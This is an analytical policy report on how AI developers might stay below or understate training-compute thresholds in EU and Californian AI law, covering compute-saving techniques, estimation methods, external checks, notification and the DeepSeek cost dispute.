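Banks face similar thresholds based on their total assets. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American banks that stayed above $10 billion for four consecutive quarters had to run annual stress tests, which forecast their losses in a bad economy, and publish the results. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reported banks bunching just below $10 billion. In 2019, regulators replaced a single threshold at $50 billion with several others. A Federal Reserve Economic Commentary covering 2016 to 2023 found that bunching then shrank below $50 billion and appeared below the new thresholds at $100 billion and $250 billion. Because the bunching moved when the rules changed, it is unlikely to be caused by something particular to banks of those sizes.

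*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) infers the cost of regulation from the amount of bunching. The estimated cost is substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. A notch model that uses a company's own estimate of AI compliance costs is therefore likely to predict too much avoidance.

The clearest example in the AI industry is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips. The limit for the connections was 600 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia's A100 reached. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with connections of 400 gigabytes per second, and later made the H800 by slowing the connections of its newer H100. In October 2023 the government dropped connection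 speed from the test and based it on total performance and performance relative to chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test, so no statistics are needed to show that it designed the chip to the published limit. Doing so was lawful and sacrificed little, since the A800 kept the A100's full arithmetic speed. The government took about a year to close the gap. The case shows that a leading AI company will redesign a product around a regulatory number when a large market depends on it, though resizing a training run is a separate decision with different tradeoffs.

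### Why the test says little about AI models

Researchers could apply the merger test to AI models, but it would probably miss all but the most blatant avoidance. Suppose 40 models lie within a few multiples of 10^25 FLOP and a researcher sorts them into ten equal bands. Each band should hold about four models. A 45 per cent excess, like the one in the merger data, would put about six in the band just below the threshold, but chance alone would put six or more there about one time in five. The band would need nine models for the excess to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

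The figures are also uncertain. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that developers of most well-known commercial models don't disclose their training compute, so researchers rely on outside estimates. Garicano and colleagues showed how much error can matter by adding it to a simulated population of firms. The bulge below the threshold was visible when errors were typically around 15 per cent, but almost impossible to see when about a third of the figures were off by more than a factor of 1.65. As with merger prices, the missing figures may not be missing at random.

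A cluster might also have nothing to do with the law. Companies buy chips in similar quantities and aim for similar prices, so several might arrive at 8 × 10^24 FLOP independently. If the Commission changes its threshold, the best check would be whether the cluster moves with it, as it did for banks. Researchers could also compare models on the European market with models that developers never offer there. Without such comparisons, the presence or absence of a small cluster is only weak evidence of whether developers are avoiding the threshold.

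### Reasons to look bigger

The notch model leaves out any benefit from being known to have crossed the line, which can be large for an AI company. A reputation for leading the field attracts investors, customers and recruits, since researchers prefer to work where they will have the most compute. A company that complies with the systemic-risk rules can also present itself as both important and responsible. If these benefits are worth more than K, the company has no reason to stay below the line and may even exaggerate to appear above it. This probably applies most to firms trying to join the leading group, which are also the firms most likely to be near a threshold.

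These pressures discourage understatement only when the audience looks at the number the law uses. Customers and investors mostly judge an AI company by test scores, demonstrations and revenue, and few ask for a FLOP count. Many French firms filed public accounts because lenders, customers and suppliers wanted to see them, yet the same accounts contained the understated head counts. An AI company can likewise advertise a model as one of the best in the world without disclosing its training compute.

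A company that wants to look responsible may publish thorough tests that reveal a dangerous ability, or it may be reluctant to admit that its product has one. Praise for a model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how candid its developer will be about the specific abilities that trigger safeguards.

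## How capability can rise while counted training compute does not

A developer that stops just below a threshold gives up much less if it can improve the model in ways that the law doesn't count. Engineers routinely use several such techniques, even when there is no rule to avoid. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute each of four techniques can replace: fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models, model expansion and extra computation at the time of use. Their legal analysis dates from December 2024, before the Commission's guidelines and SB 53, and lawmakers have since closed some of the gaps it identified.

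### What goes into the total

In the annex to its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes any compute used to directly update the model's parameters, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts if the data are private. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

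When counting training compute, providers can leave out what they spend on testing the finished model, on failed experiments, and on research that only teaches engineers better methods. They can also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, to train reward models (separate models that score the attempts in reinforcement learning), and to train a larger model that the new one learns from.

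Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 for private synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. Omitting any one of the three would bring the total below the 10^25 threshold.

The exemptions allow some of these subtractions. If 1.2 × 10^24 of the reinforcement learning figure went into training a reward model, the total falls to 9.8 × 10^24. If the developer publishes its synthetic data, it can argue for subtracting the whole 2 × 10^24. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that made the data itself, so the Commission might reject the argument, but the exemption makes no exception for a provider's own data. Providers may also use any estimate they judge accurate to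 within 30 per cent, and a good-faith estimate of 9 × 10^24 would be within that margin.

California's list is shorter and doesn't mention synthetic data. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. If the developer in the example used ten times the compute in each part, it would use 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all, but could argue that only 9 × 10^25 were training. A court could disagree, because the word "include" doesn't necessarily make the list exhaustive.

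### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning uses little compute and mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could label a second large training run as fine-tuning. For example, it might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, use another 4 × 10^25 to train it on general data, and claim that neither part passed the federal threshold at the time, which was 10^26.

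To separate disguised retraining from ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos calculated how much extra compute produces a detectable improvement. They used the 2022 *Chinchilla* study, which measured how loss falls as compute grows. Loss in that study varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so they required a fall of 2 per cent to be about 95 per cent confident that a model had improved. Loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2 per cent fall requires compute to grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144. They rounded this 14.4 per cent increase to 15 per cent and proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning only above that share, so that developers could adjust a model to human preferences without affecting the total.

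The Commission and California go further by counting all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer itself, with no minimum share. A developer can no longer keep a second training run out of the count by giving it another name. But a developer at 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the European threshold by using 1 per cent more compute to make its model safer.

The 15 per cent figure now looks too generous, because newer methods improve performance far more per operation than extra pre-training does. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, examines the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer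 that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training gets the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough, since it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

The later training in that example takes 10 per cent as much compute as the pre-training, so it would not have counted under a 15 per cent rule. Counting it only raises the cost from $20 million to $22 million, whereas an equally good model made the older way would have cost $202 million. A developer can count every operation honestly and still report about a ninth of the compute that an equally capable model would once have required.

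This may change as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, though it expected that pace to last not much more than a year. Once reinforcement learning makes up a third or half of all training compute, leaving it out would matter a great deal, and the omission would fall under both the European and Californian rules.

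### Distillation and other reuse

Distillation saves compute because a small model, the student, usually learns more from the answers of a larger one, the teacher, than from the same amount of ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing existing models in this way reduces the compute needed by up to about tenfold.

A new model can need less training compute if it learns from existing ones. Orca, a language model with 13 billion parameters, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 using about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT, another language model, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In kickstarting, a reinforcement learning technique, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new one. In one experiment, the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. In reincarnation, a related technique, researchers reuse earlier agents to train a new one, which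 takes 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old agent and 2 to 5 times less to beat it.

The tenfold figure is better read as an upper limit. A student ten times smaller than its teacher may also be a worse model, and results from agents that learn by trial and error may not carry over to language models. Pistillo and Villalobos also compare distilled language models with normally trained ones, and find that the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute for the same performance, a 2.5-fold reduction. To match a model trained normally with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a student would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP with a tenfold reduction, but 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with a 2.5-fold reduction, which is still over the European threshold.

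When a developer distills a student model from a teacher model, the Commission counts the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data, but not the compute that trained the teacher. If a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 1 × 10^24 to generate data and trains the student with 4 × 10^24, the student's counted total is 5 × 10^24, half the 10^25 threshold. The developer has systemic-risk duties for the teacher if it sells the teacher in Europe, but it may prefer to keep the teacher in-house.

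When a developer copies the old model's weights (its parameters) into the new one, the Commission counts the compute that trained those weights toward the new model's total. A developer reusing the same old model can therefore get very different totals depending on whether the new model starts from the old weights or only imitates the old outputs.

Under SB 53, a student model with fresh weights isn't a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's training almost certainly doesn't count toward the student's compute in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a $5 million clause on distilling frontier models, but New York's final law dropped it, so the teacher's training almost certainly doesn't count there either.

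There are two arguments for leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total. If the teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP counted toward every student, even a weak model small enough to run on a phone would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. And a developer that trains a student on another company's model often can't know how much compute went into that model. Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless want regulators to cover any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or to apply a threshold ten times lower to models made by reuse. A tenfold cut assumes the largest plausible saving, so it would also catch models that saved far less. New York's $5 million minimum avoided both problems by covering only expensive distillation from frontier models, although that sum would buy more distillation each year as computing became cheaper.

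European regulators have another way to regulate a student model. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Harned describes a company that never offers its teacher model in the EU but sells a student model there that was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. He doubts that this would always work, because under the AI Act, benchmarks and other indicators can also show that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission had not yet specified those indicators when it issued its guidelines, so it would probably have to find the student model and designate it.

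### Expanding and combining models

Model expansion adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training it. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which expansion saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. One method saved 44.7 per cent on the language model BERT-Base but only 22.5 per cent on GPT2-Medium. The 76 per cent saving was on an image model, and the same method saved 39.2 per cent on BERT-Base. These models are far smaller than one trained with 10^25 FLOP, and the savings may differ at that scale.

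A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including the starting model, would get the capability of a 10^25 FLOP run if the compute saving were 20 per cent, and of a 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP run if it were 76 per cent. Under the guidelines, the starting model's training counts, so the developer can't reset its total to zero when it adds parameters. Counting that training also reduces the saving in any experiment where the researchers left it out.

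In California, growing a model is probably a "material modification", which has the same effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same list as SB 53 but replaces "material" with "substantial". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. Adding parameters during training fits that definition poorly, so the bill may accidentally reopen a gap that California closed. The bill would also let officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even as algorithms improve.

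Developers can also merge the weights of several models, which Harned expected to make training compute hard to determine. The Commission settled the question by adding up the compute used to produce all the merged weights. A related method, mixture of agents, keeps the models separate and has some improve on the answers of others. Harned describes researchers who used it to combine six openly available models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality. No weights change, so there is no combined training run to count, even if the group outperforms each of its members.

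### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and spend more compute each time it answers. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and have a checker pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) above the level that suits a model's size usually replaces about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Gains then level off, except in mathematics and coding, where five to six orders of magnitude of inference can replace three to four of training. Answers in these fields are easier to check, so generating more of them continues to improve results.

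These estimates come from a 2023 study by Villalobos and David Atkinson. In a later comparison on a mathematics test, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. In another, on a coding test, 1,000 times the inference helped more than 100 times the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

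For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the efficient level of inference is about 10^11 FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). Raising inference to 10^14 FLOP per token would give the model roughly the ability of one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold, even though it would perform like a model trained with ten times the threshold. The extra inference compute does not count under either the Commission's list or SB 53.

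The extra computation needed to run the model limits how often this is worthwhile. The developer saves about 10^26 operations in training but spends about 10^14 more on each token, so about a trillion tokens use up the saving. A chatbot with 100 million users who each receive 1,000 tokens a day would reach that in ten days. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect the expense to discourage developers from avoiding thresholds in this way. But a laboratory doing its own research, or a criminal group looking for flaws in a bank's software, may need far fewer tokens and value each one more.

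One proposal is to convert excess inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. That would be hard to apply, because the amount of inference can change from one request to the next. When a developer releases a model's weights, each user decides how long to let the model run, and the developer may never find out. The Commission can designate a model based on what it can do with more computation, but California has no such power.

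| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | About tenfold for reasoning methods (Epoch AI) | Closed: all of it counts | Closed: all of it counts |
| Synthetic data | No separate estimate | Narrowed: private data count, public data don't | Unclear: not mentioned |
| Distillation | Up to about tenfold, 2.5-fold in one comparison of language models | Narrowed: generating private data counts, training the teacher doesn't | Open |
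| Expansion | 20 to 76 per cent | Narrowed: the starting model counts, but no adjustment for the saving | Probably the same |
| More inference | About 100-fold for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Open, apart from designation | Open |

### Did any developer choose a technique because of a threshold?

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke a pattern in which each earlier numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute to continue the pattern. Epoch AI can't give exact figures but estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

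Epoch AI attributes the drop to cost and time. Reasoning methods offered larger gains per dollar than more pre-training, but OpenAI could not yet apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. Experiments on a larger model take longer and use more compute, and good data for reasoning training were scarce. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's weakness at coding against a smaller Anthropic model as "a big disaster". OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

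The blogger tymchow argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that larger pre-training runs still improved models, but that developers had found less expensive ways to get the same improvement. If he is right, the smaller run was not a sign that pre-training had stopped working. He estimated the relationship between pre-training compute and test scores from eight text-only Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other and which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 did about as well as that relationship predicts, or better.

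The thresholds explain little about why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's illustrative costs correspond to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model like GPT-5 and 2.9 × 10^26 for one like GPT-4.5. The conversion is crude, but it puts both models over the European threshold, so the smaller run would not have spared OpenAI any duties there. It puts GPT-5 below the American threshold of 10^26, but Trump had revoked the federal order in January 2025, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September, after GPT-5 was out. OpenAI might have anticipated a state law, but it had sufficient commercial reasons for the smaller run without one. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that it saw the smaller run as a temporary response to the state of the technology.

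Meanwhile, OpenAI's overall use of compute grew. Based on press reports of projected budgets, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users. Much of that work would fall under the Commission's exemption for experiments that only teach engineers better methods. A regulator that looked only at the counted compute of OpenAI's flagship would have seen a decline in 2025, even though the company nearly doubled its spending on research and development compute that year.

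OpenAI would have made much the same choices if it had wanted to avoid a threshold, because the cheapest way to build a good model in 2025 also lowered counted training compute. A choice that makes little commercial sense without the threshold would be better evidence of avoidance. For example, a company might publish valuable synthetic data shortly before its counted compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, or run a popular chatbot at 1,000 times the normal inference cost when a larger training run would be cheaper.

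## How training compute is reported and how outsiders check it

Every training compute total starts as the developer's own calculation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two methods, one based on the chips and the other on the model's design. The Commission allows an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported figure and requires the provider to document its assumptions.

### Estimating from the chips

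The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, or the average share of that peak the chips reach. Utilisation is always below 100 per cent because chips wait for data and for each other, and stop when something fails.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days. The Commission puts an H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most 2.56 × 10^25 operations. The estimate then depends on utilisation.

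| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute | Against the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Just above |
| 45% | 1.15 × 10^25 | Above |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10^25 | Above |

The run crosses the threshold at about 39 per cent, and every value in the table is plausible for a large run. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its own examples. If the developer assumes 35 per cent and the chips reach 45 per cent, its figure of 9.0 × 10^24 is still within the permitted error. If they reach 50 per cent, the true total is 43 per cent higher than the estimate, which exceeds the permitted error. The margin applies only to a developer's best judgement, so a developer whose own records show 45 per cent can't honestly report a figure based on 35.

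One of the Commission's own examples is an image model that took 200,000 hours of chip time. At 50 per cent utilisation, its total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the lower threshold of 10^23. At 45 per cent, it would be 9.7 × 10^22, just below the threshold.

Engineers also use "utilisation" in two senses. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip is doing any work at all, but the formula uses the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chip achieves. The first can exceed 90 per cent in a run where the second is below 50 per cent. A developer that used the monitoring figure by mistake could report more than twice the true total, so errors here don't all favour the developer.

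### Estimating from the model's design

The architecture-based estimate counts the operations that training required, regardless of how the chips were used. For a standard language model, the Commission approximates this count as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

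A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and one trained on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10^25. The developer knows the parameter and token counts well, so this method leaves less room for judgement than one that assumes a utilisation rate. However, the approximation is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the calculation should count only that fraction. The approximation also doesn't cover the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning, which need a separate count.

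The two methods are most useful together. If the design implies 9 × 10^24 operations and the chips could have performed 2.56 × 10^25, the implied utilisation is about 35 per cent, which is believable. An implied utilisation of 5 per cent would suggest that the developer had left out some of the training, or that the chips were also doing something else. However, a provider only has to send the Commission one estimate and a description of the method used.

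### Notifying before training ends

Providers have to make this estimate before the large pre-training run starts, when utilisation is still a forecast. In the example above, a developer that expected 35 per cent utilisation would have no reason to notify. If the chips then reached 42 per cent, the run would cross the threshold on the 28th day. But the developer would see the higher speed in the first few days, and its two-week notification period would start when it knew that the run would cross the threshold.

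The Commission also expected any provider that had already trained, was training or was planning a systemic-risk model for release after 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks of that date. It should therefore have received the first notifications by mid-August.

### What outsiders can see

Developers used to publish more about training compute. OpenAI reported about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Withholding has since spread. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models. Epoch AI considers its estimates high-precision for only nine, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those three companies made all ten of the models whose estimates Epoch AI calls speculative, and the list gives no number for eight of the ten.

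Epoch AI uses the same formulas as the Commission where it can, applying them to published parameter counts, training data or chip hours. Otherwise it works from less direct information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". From similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4. Applying that percentage to Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4 gives 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 anyway, because it outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that amount.

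For language models with no such clues, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score across models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across the tests. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because the extra computation they use when answering raises their scores.

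Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute was known, hiding the true figure and estimating it from scores. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the European threshold. The method overestimated compute for all three Chinese models in the check, one of them by a factor of 4.6. It overestimates compute for efficient developers because their models score better than their compute would predict.

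A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 after using 1.2 × 10^25 would be well within the method's error, and one that had found a better algorithm could wrongly appear to have underreported. Different methods can also give very different estimates for the same model. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 from test scores is 6.4 × 10^25, while its illustrative costs for a model of that kind, at Heim and Koessler's price, imply more than four times as much. External estimates can show that a model is far above a threshold, but they can't settle cases near it, where developers have an incentive to underreport.

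### Forecasts and counts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 per cent typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

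The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, beside Epoch AI's count.

| Threshold | Epoch AI's count, to mid-2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and 22 more that might exceed it | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 with a numerical estimate | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | None with a numerical estimate | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

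In a separate projection, Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030.

Kumar and Manning tested their model on the years 2020 to 2023 and found that the actual counts always fell within the predicted ranges. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than the "considerable" evidence they call it, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. The ranges are also wide. The underlying data come from Epoch AI, which says its databases are limited by what companies and laboratories make public, so the forecast has gaps where developers publish nothing. The forecast's direction is much more certain than its exact numbers, because any fixed threshold will catch more models each year as long as spending on training keeps growing.

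Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year. But whether any model was covered would then depend on the reported size of one run. If the leading developer had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and reported 2 × 10^26, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 instead of 5 × 10^25, and competitors with models between those two figures would take on duties they didn't owe.

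### Which models providers have notified

As of early October 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published its required list of models with systemic risk. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025 and discussed compliance with them, and most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary code of practice. The Commission does not say there how many notifications it has received, name any models or mention any designations. No reliable source confirms an online claim that it designated three models in May 2026.

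No model is publicly known to have been notified to the Commission, though Epoch AI believes at least 33 have crossed the threshold. This gap isn't evidence that anyone broke the law. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list fall under the August 2027 deadline for older models. Some of the others are video generators, which may not count as general-purpose, or models that their developers may never have offered in Europe. The models that should be on the Commission's list by now are mostly newer ones, about which outsiders have the least information. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that about 32 models will cross 10^25 in 2026.

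In December 2024, the European Commission wrote that a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, but Epoch AI's list includes models from a dozen developers. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, before the Commission could fine providers, that an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been open with the office while larger ones hesitated to share information.

Outsiders can check compliance much better when the law requires a public document. By early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 of the training content summaries that providers must publish, and it believed 20 more were due (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the omission may be lawful if Sol was built from Luna. Among Chinese providers, the group found a summary only from MiniMax.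 According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent formal requests on 29 August to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries. Nobody outside the Commission could draw up a similar list of missing notifications, because notifications are confidential.

### The DeepSeek dispute

The best-known accusation of understating compute is against DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. Both came close to the leading American models, and the low cost of V3 helped set off a sharp fall in American technology shares.

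The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. The report assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. Training would take about 57 days on the 2,048 chips it describes. The report says the total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Because the total is based on a rental price, it also excludes the cost of buying the chips. Many commentators nevertheless treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3.

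The report contains enough detail to use both of the Commission's methods. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The hardware method gives about 5 × 10^24, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. But DeepSeek did much of the training with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, and the Commission counts operations at every precision equally. With the 8-bit speed, the same 50 per cent gives 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The design-based figure is better here because it doesn't depend on a guess about utilisation.

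DeepSeek released V3's weights, so anyone can check the number of parameters, but only DeepSeek knows the number of training tokens. V3 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times the stated number, to cross 10^25 FLOP.

Critics mostly disputed a different claim, about the size of DeepSeek's chip stock. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't discuss them because US export controls barred their sale to China. He offered no documents. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several related types, including some that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China at the time. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get around the controls. Nvidia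 replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

Even if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, it could have trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Owning the rest would mean the company had spent far more than $5.6 million in total, which DeepSeek's own caveat already implied. Secret H100s would be a serious matter under export law, and a company that had them would have a strong reason to hide them, but they alone would not show that the V3 figure was false. Amodei, who was then arguing for tighter export controls, wrote in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in training costs.

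In a paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800s. In the supplementary material, it acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory work on a smaller model. DeepSeek had omitted the A100s from the V3 report, although they were used for experiments rather than the run it had priced. On the evidence made public in 2025, its figure for V3 was narrow and labelled as such, the size of its chip stock remained disputed, and nobody had shown that it understated the compute used to train V3.

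The figure still affected the debate over European thresholds. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, who said in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Regnier said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with tests of capability. Pinsent Masons said the Commission could lower the threshold to catch efficient models, or raise it because so many models already exceeded it. The firm also thought the Commission was very likely to consider designating a model as widely used as DeepSeek's, whatever its training compute.

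## Choosing what counts as a model, a release or a provider

Most of these duties fall on a company that releases a particular model. A developer can therefore measure its training compute accurately and still have none of them, because the system counts as part of an older model, because the developer hasn't released it, or because the law makes another company responsible.

### Three tiers of avoision

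Yew and colleagues sort possible avoision under the AI Act into three tiers. In the first, a firm tries to escape the Act's scope. It might place a person between an AI model's advice and the customer, then argue that the product no longer fits the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a system to run on machines and act with some autonomy. People tend to follow such advice even when it is wrong, so the harm could be much the same. As a precedent, Yew and colleagues cite seed producers that responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering seeds with radiation and chemicals. The new crops had similar qualities but did not technically count as genetically modified.

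In the second tier, a firm claims an exemption. The Act doesn't apply to AI that a firm develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, so a firm might label commercial work as research and gradually use the results in its products. Japan used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

The third tier covers firms that stay under the Act but try to fall into a less strictly regulated category. AI systems for education are "high-risk" and face stricter requirements than general-purpose models. A company that sells to schools might therefore present its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful for teaching, much as Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck.

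There is little documented conduct to support these hypotheses so far, and some of the precedents are failed attempts. Several American defendants tried unsuccessfully to bring revenue-raising work under the "experimental use" exemption in patent law. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to what it did on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case. Yew and colleagues accept that some of the strategies they describe may prove implausible once courts interpret the AI Act.

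### When a new version is a new model

Developers often release several versions built on one pre-training run. The European Commission calls everything from the start of that run the model's lifecycle and treats every version within it as the same model. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, then adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning for a second version and another 2 × 10^24 for a third. The third version brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission, whatever it names that version. From then on, the provider must assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments before key decisions.

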